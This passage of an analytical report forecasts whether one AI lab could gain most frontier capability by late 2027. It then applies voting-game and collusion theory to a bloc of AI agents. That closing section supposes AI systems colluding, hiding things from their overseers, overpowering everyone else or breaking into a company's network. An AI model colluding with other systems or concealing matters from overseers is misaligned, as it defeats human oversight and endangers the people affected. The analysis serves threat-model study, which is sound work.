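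Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a speedup in AI progress to how much faster the researchers must be. Capability grows through both more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the improvement in algorithms. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in this report's earlier example, algorithms must improve about 2.9 times as fast to double the overall pace.

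Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about eightfold here. Cotra estimates four- to ninefold, rising to perhaps tenfold because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had answered in an earlier survey and how long they had spent on it. Cotra's estimate relies on METR's twofold figure rather than the surveys, and it assumes that labour and compute matter equally.

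### The sceptics and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and writer Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that research gets harder as the easy gains run out, so labs need ever more resources, possibly including better AI, just to keep up the same pace.

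Naam's essay, published on 27 September, six weeks before METR's report, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had also expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that, but a doubled pace is still far from a runaway one, and Naam's main estimate could still be right.

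Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared forecasts of how long a task AI can finish against data from inside two labs. Forecasts based on benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for work its agents do reliably, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will soon do a year's research alone. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, because METR compared scores on the same index before and after October 2025, and a constant bias in the index would affect both periods equally.

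Computing power is a more serious obstacle. An AI researcher can propose a thousand experiments a day, but they all need chips to run on. If compute for experiments were the only limit on progress, extra labour would add nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the new evidence rules this out, since progress roughly doubled while compute kept growing at its old rate.

Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could never discover them. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

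Overall, Davidson thinks a self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely, but that it "could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

If labour becomes cheap but experiments remain expensive, the lab with the most chips benefits most. That would favour a few large labs over everyone else, which fits Lambert's expectation in *Lossy self-improvement* that two or three labs will form an oligopoly without a sudden takeoff. It would not by itself favour one large lab over the others, because no lab used more than about 28 per cent of the five leaders' combined compute at the end of 2025.

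A strong loop could also fail to produce a dominant lab, because AI helps every lab that can use it. Ho's test for whether a method narrows a gap works in reverse here, so AI research tools widen the gap only if the leader's tools are better than its rivals'. OpenAI's researchers have their own agents, and a smaller lab can rent Claude or GPT unless Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve it. If the leader's private model is three months ahead of the best public one, a rival whose own models are eight months behind may be only three months behind in the tools its researchers use.

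### A simple model of the gap

Whether a faster leader becomes dominant depends on how its extra speed compares with the rate at which rivals catch up. Measure progress in old-pace months, meaning the amount the frontier used to advance in one month. The leader moves at speed *a*. The follower moves at speed *b* by its own work, plus a fraction *k* of the gap each month, because it copies, hires and distills. The gap changes by *a* − *b* − *k* × gap every month, and it stops changing when

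gap = (a − b) / k

Suppose the leader moves at twice the old pace and the follower at the old pace, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If the follower also closes a quarter of the gap each month by copying, the gap settles at four months of progress at the old pace. If it closes only a tenth, the gap settles at ten months. The gap stops growing in both cases because a larger gap gives the follower more to copy.

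| Leader's extra speed (a − b) | k = 0.5 a month | k = 0.25 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |

One estimate of *k* comes from the period after OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's lead fell from 7.5 ECI points to 0.9 in ten weeks, during which it released no better model. If rivals' own work added the usual 14 points a year, copying must have closed about half of the remaining gap each month, so *k* was about 0.5. That is probably near the top of the range, because several rivals were already working on reasoning models when o1 came out. A lab with a tenth of the compute will catch up more slowly, as will one with shrinking access to the leader's outputs or published research.

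The model can also be used to test whether Anthropic has been pulling away from OpenAI. In October 2025 Anthropic's best model was about three months behind OpenAI's. If Anthropic had then moved at twice the old pace and OpenAI at the old pace, a year later Anthropic would have been ahead by about 3.7 months of progress at the old pace with *k* at 0.25, or 6.1 months with *k* at 0.1, which is four to seven ECI points. In late November 2026 their best public models were level, so OpenAI has very probably sped up too. The test can't rule out a private lead, since Anthropic may hold back more than OpenAI does.

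METR's figures suggest a smaller advantage than the example assumes. They are 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, and the difference of 0.5 gives a settled gap of one to five months. The comparison is rough because the two figures have different baselines and the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's models.

### When the lead feeds itself

The model so far treats the leader's extra speed as fixed, but if that speed comes from having better AI, it should grow with the gap. Suppose each month of lead adds *h* to the leader's speed advantage. The gap then settles at (a − b) / (k − h), where *a* − *b* now covers only advantages that don't come from the lead itself, such as more chips. If *h* is larger than *k*, a small lead keeps growing until it is very large.

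METR's study allows a crude estimate of *h*. AI added about 0.7 to Anthropic's speed while the company's models advanced by about 24 months of progress at the old pace, which is about 0.03 per month of progress. If the whole gain came in the second half of that advance, *h* would be about 0.06. Both values are below 0.1, the slowest catch-up rate in the table. With *h* at 0.03, the settled gaps of four and ten months in the earlier example become about 4.5 and 14 months. Feedback this strong would make a slow follower's position noticeably worse but would not produce a runaway leader.

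*h* could rise quickly as AI takes over the remaining parts of the work. If automation raises a lab's speed from two times the old pace to three over the next 12 old-pace months of progress, *h* is about 0.08, still just under the slowest catch-up rate. If it raises the lab's speed to ten times the old pace over the same amount of progress, *h* is about 0.67, which is higher than the rate at which rivals caught up with o1. A lab a few months ahead would then gain speed faster than its rivals could catch up for as long as the acceleration lasted, unless they were using equally good tools.

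The old dispute is mostly about *h* and *k*, which nobody can yet measure well. Sceptics expect *h* to stay low because experiments and hard ideas hold research back. Those who expect a single winner think *h* will jump once people are no longer the slowest part of research. The leader can also lower *k* by keeping its best models and methods to itself, as Anthropic did with the redacted evidence. A lab that withheld both would need much less feedback to pull away from its followers.

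### The same lag, a larger gap

Analysts usually report a follower's lag in calendar months, which can hide a growing lead. Suppose a follower always trails by three months. At the frontier's old pace of 14 ECI points a year, that lag is a gap of 3.5 points. If everyone moves four times as fast, the same lag is a gap of 14 points.

The table shows how such a follower does on a test with the slope of ARC-AGI when the leader solves half the tasks. The last column gives the leader's share of the pair's combined effective capacity. This assumes that both have equal compute and that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year at first, then faster in step with progress.

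| Pace of progress | Gap in ECI points | Follower solves | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3.5 | 32% | 66% |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 19% | 78% |
| Four times as fast | 14 | 5% | 93% |

At the old pace of progress, a follower three months behind the leader is a serious competitor. If progress becomes four times faster, the same three-month lag leaves the follower unable to do almost any of the leader's hardest work. This is the main point of Kokotajlo's reply to Christiano, and it doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability.

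The lag may shrink as progress speeds up, because AI can also help a follower understand and rebuild what the leader has done. But better AI doesn't much shorten the roughly three months that Ho allows for training, unless labs use more chips or do smaller training runs.

A follower's lag in calendar months can look reassuring while the follower falls further behind in capability. In the example where the gap settles at ten months of progress at the old pace, the leader covers that distance in five calendar months, so the follower would seem about as far behind as Moonshot was with Kimi-K3 in July 2026. But it would trail by almost 12 ECI points, nearly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released a year apart.

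## Combining the evidence into a forecast

A rival with enough chips can partly make up for a weaker model, so whether the leader is dominant depends on compute as well as on how many months its rivals lag. Combining the two gives a rough answer for late 2026. The same calculation gives the lead one lab would need to hold most of the leading labs' capacity.

### The shares in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on the ECI in late November, so Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lag of zero. In the September data, Google and SpaceXAI were about five months behind the leader and Meta about six. The compute figures are the projections for December 2026, which start from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

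Google's projected compute is 4.12 million H100-equivalents. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, Google's five-month lag multiplies the compute it needs per task by 13^(5/12), or 2.91. Its chips therefore do as much work as 1.41 million would at Anthropic or OpenAI, which is 11 per cent of the five labs' combined effective capacity of 12.7 million.

| Lab | Lag (months) | Compute (millions) | Share if costs fall 3-fold a year | Share if costs fall 13-fold | Share at 13-fold with a hidden OpenAI lead |
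|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 5.23 | 35% | 41% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 4.76 | 32% | 38% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4.12 | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Meta | 6 | 2.59 | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 1.60 | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one and that no other lab has anything better than it has released. OpenAI would then have more than half of the total. If Anthropic had the same hidden lead instead, it would have 53 per cent. Without a hidden lead, the two labs together have about two-thirds of the total in the low case and nearly four-fifths in the 13-fold case. Neither is close to dominance, because the two are almost the same size. Even if the other three labs shut down, OpenAI would have only 52 per cent.

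Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, without the projection, give OpenAI 44 per cent and Anthropic 30 per cent at the 13-fold rate. Those estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI's share ranges from 36 to 50 per cent across the interval for its compute, and Anthropic's ranges from 23 to 38 per cent across the interval for its own.

### How long a lead would give one lab half

Suppose one lab leads and every rival is the same number of months behind. The leader has more than half of the effective capacity once the extra cost of lagging outweighs the rivals' larger combined compute:

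lead needed (months) = 12 × ln(R / C) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

C is the leader's compute and R is its rivals' combined compute. In December 2025 OpenAI had 1.743 million H100-equivalents and the other four labs had 4.384 million, so R / C was 2.52. The natural logarithm of 2.52 is 0.922 and that of 13 is 2.565, so the lead needed is 12 × 0.922 / 2.565, or 4.3 months. To hold 80 per cent, the leader needs four times its rivals' combined effective capacity. Replacing R / C with 4R / C raises the lead needed to 10.8 months.

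| Leader, with its December 2025 compute | R / C | Half, 13-fold fall | Half, 7-fold fall | Half, 3-fold fall | 80 per cent, 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.52 | 4.3 months | 5.7 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.87 | 4.9 months | 6.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Anthropic | 4.15 | 6.7 months | 8.8 | 15.5 | 13.1 |

The 7-fold column is near the middle of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found.

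A lead of 4.3 months equals about 5 ECI points at the usual pace. OpenAI was more than 5 points ahead of its nearest rival on 69 of the 604 days between December 2024 and August 2026, and no other lab had a lead that large. About half of those days came after GPT-5.5 Pro's release in April 2026, when Anthropic already had the unreleased Mythos Preview at about the same level. The only period when OpenAI very probably did lead by that much was the five weeks or so after o1 came out. That period would probably be longer without DeepSeek, which closed the gap but is not one of the five labs.

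The average lead of 2.3 months would give a lab with OpenAI's compute about 39 per cent of capability, and the record lead of 6.5 months about 61 per cent. No lead has come near the 10.8 months needed for 80 per cent. Chinese labs trail by seven or eight months, and if all four of OpenAI's rivals were that far behind, OpenAI would have about two-thirds.

The formula overstates the lead a lab needs when some rivals are already far behind. With Google, SpaceXAI and Meta five or six months behind and compute at the levels projected for December 2026, OpenAI would pass a half share with a 2.9-month lead over Anthropic. Anthropic would need a 4.3-month lead over OpenAI.

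If progress and cost declines speed up by the same factor, the lead a lab needs shrinks in months but not in points. At twice the old pace, a lab with OpenAI's compute would need a lead of a little over two months instead of 4.3, but still about 5 points.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

Anthropic is projected to have 34 per cent of the five labs' compute by December 2027, and OpenAI 28 per cent. The table shows how far ahead of the other each of these two labs would have to be to hold more than half of the effective capacity, assuming the other three labs keep their present lags.

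| Yearly fall in cost | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI | OpenAI's lead over Anthropic | Chance that either has more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.0 months | 22.6 months | under 1% |
| 7-fold | 2.8 months | 6.6 months | 19% |
| 13-fold | 1.2 months | 3.7 months | 45% |

The chances in the last column assume that the gap between the two labs follows a bell curve centred on zero. The average gap in the public record is 2.3 months, which implies a standard deviation of about three months. Weighting the three cost rates equally gives a chance of about one in five.

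That estimate could be too high, because part of Anthropic's extra spending went on more expensive chips and its compute may not grow fourfold a year. It could also be too low, because the bell curve doesn't account for a lead that helps the leader pull further ahead. One in five still seems a fair forecast. Even if one system did become dominant, the runner-up would probably have around a third, which is a much stronger rival than De Beers faced in its early decades.

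An 80 per cent share is far less likely. Anthropic would need to be 9.6 months ahead of every rival, even with its projected compute and a 13-fold fall in cost. On the bell curve, the chance of such a lead is well under 1 per cent, so nearly all of the real chance comes from things the curve leaves out, such as strong feedback from AI research, a merger or a government project. One in 20 is perhaps a reasonable estimate, though it is a judgement rather than a calculated figure.

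### What forecasters and markets expect

Most published forecasts are about which lab will have the best model on a certain date, not how much of the total capability it will have. Early in 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank, but the forecaster gave more weight to talent and automation and picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year, with Google and OpenAI tied for second. The forecaster thought OpenAI might retake the lead but was unlikely to pull "dominatingly ahead". These predictions have held up fairly well, except that Google was about five months behind by September.

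Betting markets have done worse. In December 2025, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65 per cent chance at the end of June. On the ECI, OpenAI was first in March and Anthropic in June. Google also was not first in March on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

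Google was again the favourite in October, when Polymarket gave it a 70 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of the month, against 23 per cent for Anthropic and under 1 per cent for OpenAI (reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026). Yet OpenAI had tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index in September, so the market was presumably based on a ranking that measures different things.

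For coding, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi about which company will top the LiveBench coding table on 31 December. In late August, when Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by two points, traders paid nearly 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic wins. A panel of eight gave Anthropic a 35 per cent chance and OpenAI 36.7 per cent. Neither the market price nor the panel's estimates suggest that anyone expected a runaway leader.

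Anthropic forecasts a much wider gap, arguing that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. If costs fall 13-fold each year, Chinese labs would then need 13 to 169 times as much compute per task as the leader. Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. Several American labs would share the lead, so it would weaken foreign competition without making any one of them dominant.

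### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 13-fold fall in cost includes gains from better hardware, which the H100-equivalent figures already count. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If they are comparing yearly rates on a logarithmic scale, hardware explains a sixth of the fall, leaving a fall of about 8.5-fold a year. A lab with OpenAI's December 2025 compute would then need 5.2 months instead of 4.3.

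Some estimates of the yearly fall are higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives falls of 16- to 26-fold a year at several levels of ability, though the discussion there includes a warning that such figures overstate the progress from algorithms. At 26-fold, the lead needed drops to 3.4 months.

Using public scores in place of private ones is the error most likely to change the answer, because a hidden lead of three months is enough to turn a near-tie into a majority. November's top score of 174 is also hard to compare with September's 162.5, because Epoch AI announced a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November.

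Outsiders can't use Anthropic's internal version of the index to settle the matter. According to Hugo Bowne's notes on Epoch AI, it uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks and overlaps so little with the public data that the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

The total should also include open-weight models, although their copies add to no lab's share. Suppose that companies outside the five labs used 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to run open models six months behind the frontier. At the 13-fold rate, those chips would do as much work as about 0.55 million running frontier models, and OpenAI's share would fall from 44 to 39 per cent. The 2 million is an illustration, but it is well below the roughly 6 to 10 million working H100-equivalents that the five labs did not use.

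A forecast should separately list the tasks that only one system can do, instead of treating them as merely expensive for the others. Suppose OpenAI's model is the only one that can do a certain tenth of all valuable work. OpenAI would have all of that tenth and 41 per cent of the rest, or 47 per cent overall. The six-point difference understates its power over customers who need the exclusive tenth.

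### Events that would move one lab towards dominance

The sign of a withheld flagship is a lab that keeps reporting results from a model it doesn't sell. Both leaders did some of this in 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had each held models back and that OpenAI had paused work on Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause lasted only weeks. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model from October is a better example, because in November the company was still reporting an unreleased model ahead of its public ones.

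At the end of November, news reports differed on whether Anthropic was pausing releases or training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay of at least six weeks in training, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pre-training would not start until at least January. The difference matters because a lab can build a hidden lead if it stops selling but keeps training, but it loses some of its lead if it delays training. The accounts of delayed training are more specific and are probably right.

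**Acceleration at one lab only.** If AI were speeding up research at only one lab, that lab would widen its lead with each release, and evaluators inside several labs would find a speed-up only there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer and that this was beginning across the industry. OpenAI's draw with Anthropic in November supports his claim that the speed-up is not limited to one lab.

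Anthropic has also limited its own feedback. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer. By the rough measure of feedback drawn from METR's study, a two-week wait would slow Anthropic by less than 3 per cent. The rule would matter much more if the wait grew to months or if AI began to do nearly all of the research.

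**A merger or a state-run project** is the fastest route to a majority, because it needs no technical lead. If Anthropic and Google merged and ran Anthropic's model on all of Google DeepMind's chips, the combined lab would have 58 per cent of the five labs' effective capacity if costs fell 13-fold, and 53 per cent if they fell only 3-fold. A government that pooled Anthropic and OpenAI would control nearly 80 per cent at the 13-fold rate.

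An antitrust filing or an order to share compute would be the public sign. The closest event so far, mentioned in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which joined a lab to a parent company without changing the number of competing labs.

A law against publishing the weights of strong models, or a decision by the Chinese labs to stop publishing theirs, would remove the outside competition but barely change the five labs' shares. Companies were still releasing open weights in December 2026, when Amazon published Ergo.

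### Governments and slowdowns

So far governments have restricted labs rather than combined them. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its 9 June launch, according to 商傳媒, and Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a new safety filter that also blocks some harmless requests. The top model on the ECI was therefore unavailable for almost three weeks. Siegler also describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

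Restrictions like these usually affect the leader first, because its model is the first to reach any threshold, and this gives rivals time to catch up. But if a government barred a lab from selling its best model and still let the lab use it, the lab would have a withheld flagship.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement and evaluators inside each lab who have the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could also reveal hidden leads, the largest unknown in the forecast. Amodei adds that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

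If one of two equal labs slows down, the other gains. If Anthropic fell six weeks behind while OpenAI kept going, Anthropic's share in the 13-fold case would drop from 38 to 31 per cent and OpenAI's would rise from 41 to 46. If both slowed together, the ratio between their shares would stay about the same while the other labs and the open-weight developers caught up. OpenAI publicly supported pacing on 30 November but gave no details, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*. A matching delay by OpenAI that outsiders can check would count as evidence that it is slowing too.

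Current investments also make several leaders more likely than one. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Siegler points out, so they could offer more compute to whichever began to fall behind.

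## What each distribution of capability implies for the cohesion of a bloc of AI agents

Several leading AI systems are more likely than a single dominant one, so it matters whether they could act together as a bloc. That depends on how they would divide the gains and what each could get by leaving. Game theorists have exact results on both points, and experiments since 2025 offer early evidence on whether language models behave as the theory assumes.

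### Treating shares as votes

A weighted voting game gives each member a weight and sets a quota. A coalition wins the whole prize if its members' weights add up to at least the quota, and otherwise it gets nothing. For a bloc of AI systems, the weights are shares of total capability out of 100, and the quota is the share a coalition needs to win.

A member's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Endriss (2025), in *Stability in Coalitional Games*, gives the example of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, under which France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 in favour. That could never happen, because they all had even numbers of votes.

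The Shapley-Shubik index measures influence more directly. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time in random order. One of them will take the total to the quota, and a member's power is its chance of being that one:

power of member i = sum over S of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members, |S| is the number of members in group S, and the sum covers every losing group S that would win if i joined. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

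The index doesn't show whether a deal would last. For that, game theorists use the core, the set of divisions of the gains that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. If the core is empty, then whatever the deal, some subgroup could do better on its own.

A voting game has a non-empty core only if it has a veto player, a member without whom no coalition can reach the quota. Endriss proves this by considering the member who gets the most in any division in the core. The other members together get less than the whole prize, so if they could win without that member, they would leave and take all of it, and the division would not be in the core. So they cannot win without that member, who is therefore a veto player.

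The reverse also holds. If there are veto players, they can split the prize among themselves, and no group that excludes one of them can win anything. Airiau states in *Simple Games* that members without a veto get nothing in any core division.

### Three groups that need a majority

Suppose five AI systems have shares of 28, 26, 20, 16 and 10, and a bloc needs 51 to win. The top two have 54 together, which is enough. Either of them can also win with any two of the smaller three, but the smaller three have only 46 together. If the systems join a bloc one at a time, each of the top two is the one that brings it to the quota in 36 of the 120 possible orders, which gives it 30 per cent of the power. The other three have 13.3 per cent each, although their shares range from 10 to 20.

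No member of this group has a veto, because the other four always hold at least 72. The core is therefore empty, and the bargaining can go round in circles:

- The top two agree to take half each.
- The third and fourth offer the leader 60 per cent and keep 20 each.
- The second, now left with nothing, offers the third and fourth 30 each and keeps 40.
- The leader, now left out, offers the second a half share again.

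Now suppose the shares are 45, 20, 15, 12 and 8. The leader needs only one partner to win, while the others can win without it only if all four unite. The leader is decisive unless it joins first or last, so it has 60 per cent of the power and each of the others has 10. The core is still empty. If the leader kept 80 per cent of the prize and gave the smallest member 20, the other three could offer that member 25 and take 25 each.

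A member with a share of 60 wins alone, so it has all the power, and the only division in the core gives it everything. Other systems might still work for it, but they would have no bargaining position.

The step from a strong leader to a dominant one is abrupt. Kurz (2018), in *The power of the largest player*, proved that a member without full control of a group of n can have at most (n − 1)/n of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, or 80 per cent in a group of five. Kurz also shows how much the result depends on the index, using the example of four property owners who hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 per cent of a community association that decides by a two-thirds majority. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the largest owner 58 per cent of the power, while other respectable indices give between 40 and 100 per cent. Who has a veto is the same on every index, so it is a more reliable guide than the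 exact percentages.

### How much capability the bloc needs

The share of capability a bloc needs depends on its goal. A bloc that wanted to withhold work from people, as OPEC withheld oil, would need nearly all capability, because customers could turn to AI systems outside the bloc. A bloc that wanted to overpower everyone else might need about half. Breaking into one company's network might take so little capability that any strong system could do it alone, in which case the bloc's cohesion would not matter.

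Airiau shows the effect of the quota with three members whose weights are 4, 2 and 1. At a quota of 1, any of them wins alone. At 4, the largest wins alone and the other two are irrelevant. At 5, the largest needs one partner and either will do. At 6, it needs the middle member, and at 7 all three are essential.

A member has a veto if its share is larger than 100 minus the quota. In the group with shares of 28, 26, 20, 16 and 10, raising the quota from 51 to 75 gives the top two members a veto, because their shares are above 25. They can split the prize between them in any way, and the other three get nothing. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham get the same result in a game over $100 million, where requiring an 80 per cent majority makes two parties essential to every winning coalition.

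| Shares | Quota | Power of each member (%) | Veto players | Division in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 26, 20, 16, 10 | 51 | 30, 30, 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | None | None |
| 28, 26, 20, 16, 10 | 75 | 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | Top two | Top two share everything |
| 45, 20, 15, 12, 8 | 51 | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | None | None |
| 45, 20, 15, 12, 8 | 75 | 46.7, 21.7, 13.3, 13.3, 5 | Leader | Leader takes everything |
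| 60 and any others | 51 | 100 for the leader | Leader | Leader takes everything |

When the quota rises, the leader with 45 loses power on the index because it needs at least two partners instead of one. But it also gains a veto, so it receives the whole prize in the core. The results differ because the index measures how often a member is decisive, while the core depends on whether the others could reach the quota without it.

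A veto can also depend on a single point of share. The member with 26 would lose its veto if it had 25, and nobody can estimate shares of AI capability that precisely. Small errors matter less in the estimates for late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each have between about 32 and 41 per cent of the five leading labs' effective capacity, so neither has a veto at a quota of 51 and both have one at 75.

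A veto player makes it easier to settle who gets what, but it also makes the bloc easier for outsiders to break. With shares of 28, 26, 20, 16 and 10 and a quota of 75, the bloc fails if either of the top two leaves. It also fails if any two of the smaller three leave, and because these members get nothing in the core, outsiders might need to offer them very little. With a quota of 51, the members would have much more to argue about, but the bloc would survive the loss of any single member and of any pair except the top two.

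Real prizes are rarely all or nothing, which can make a bloc more stable than the voting model suggests. In another of Endriss' examples, three players earn nothing alone, while the three pairs can earn 7, 6 and 5. These sums total 18 and count each player twice, so the three together must earn at least 9 to satisfy every pair. If they earn 8, the core is empty. If they earn 10, they can split it 4.5, 3 and 2.5, and no pair gains by leaving. AI systems with complementary skills, such as one that is best at mathematics and another at software, might hold together in this way without a veto player.

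### Who would cheat

A voting game happens once, but AI systems that work side by side interact repeatedly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works out when firms in repeated contact keep to a deal. This depends on the discount factor, the value today of one dollar in the next round. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 values next round's dollar at 90 cents.

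Suppose a bloc earns 100 in every round and a member gets a share s of it. If the member cheats, it takes all 100 once, and then cooperation ends and it earns nothing more. Staying loyal is worth 100 × s / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This is at least 100 when

δ ≥ 1 − s

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the condition for two firms, and their result for any number of equal firms has the same form. Each of four equal members needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. In the group with shares of 28%, 26%, 20%, 16% and 10%, the leader needs 0.72 and the smallest member needs 0.90. In the group whose leader has a 45% share, the leader needs only 0.55, but the member with 8% needs 0.92. The smallest member has the strongest incentive to break the deal because it loses the least by ending it.

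But the condition assumes that a cheater can take the whole market, and a small firm may not have the capacity to serve it. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the largest firm is then the most tempted to cheat, because it has the most spare capacity to sell and the others can do less to punish it. If the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, and each firm's share of sales matches its share of capacity, the discount factor the group needs equals the largest firm's share of capacity. Those shares are 0.28, 0.45 and 0.60 for the three leaders in the voting examples. Concentration makes this kind of bloc harder to sustain, although the thresholds are lower than those for the smallest members.

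Each version probably fits a different kind of AI bloc. Chips limit how much ordinary work a system can take on. A system with a tenth of all capability couldn't suddenly do everybody's work, so the leader would be more likely to cheat. But if several systems were hiding something from the people who oversee them, even the smallest could reveal it in one message and collect any reward on offer. Secret schemes among many small members should therefore be fragile, provided that the members care about rewards and think someone would believe them.

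A lab with a better model also loses less when a rival punishes it for breaking an agreement. Suppose customers will pay up to $10 for a task that costs one lab $2 and its rival $4. In a price war, the cheaper lab can charge just under $4 and still earn almost $2 per task, while its rival earns nothing. If the two split the market equally, the cheaper lab needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep to the agreement, while its rival needs only 0.5. Giving the cheaper lab more of the market lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement, but only to about 0.57, because a smaller share gives the rival more reason to undercut.

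The prospect of a breakthrough also makes a deal harder to sustain, because a firm that may soon win or lose everything has less reason to keep it. For a deal between two equal firms to last, Ivaldi and colleagues find that the discount factor must be at least 1 / (2 × (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the chance in each round of an innovation that drives a firm out. This minimum rises from 0.5 when ρ is zero to 0.625 when ρ is 20 per cent, and no deal can last once ρ reaches 50 per cent. So far, no AI lab has driven out a rival by taking the lead with a better model. Cooperation would be harder to sustain if the members of a bloc came to expect that AI-driven research would soon give one of them a lasting lead.

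### Why a large member may pay for everyone

Cooperation usually takes resources, for example to watch for cheats, punish them and keep the other members informed. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson argued that one large member may provide all of these resources, because its own share of the benefit is worth more than the total it puts in. Suppose monitoring takes resources worth 30 and brings benefits worth 100, which members receive in proportion to their shares. A leader with a share of 45 gains more than it puts in even if nobody else contributes, but a leader with 28 does not, so a bloc of near equals has to negotiate over who contributes. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found this pattern in data from NATO and the United Nations, where the larger members contributed more than their proportional share. Zeckhauser (2015) explained that a player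 twice as big benefits twice as much from each unit of a shared good, other things being equal. Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that such groups contribute too little overall, because each member ignores the benefit to the others. A strong leader can therefore hold together a bloc that would break up if its members were nearly equal, but the bloc then depends on that leader's continued interest.

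### An open-weight fringe that no bloc can enrol

A bloc could make a deal with a few closed systems, but not with an open-weight model, because none of the model's many owners can bind the others.

Capability held by the fringe reduces the share that members can contribute to a bloc. Suppose open-weight models hold 30 per cent of all capability and five closed systems divide the remaining 70 in the proportions 28, 26, 20, 16 and 10. The five then hold 19.6, 18.2, 14, 11.2 and 7 per cent of the total. They cannot reach a quota of 75 per cent even if they all join. At a quota of 51, the leader has a veto because the other four hold only 50.4. If the fringe holds 40 per cent, each of the top four has a veto, so the bloc fails if any of them leaves. Near equals with a large fringe can therefore have a division that is stable in theory, even though a single defection could make the bloc collapse.

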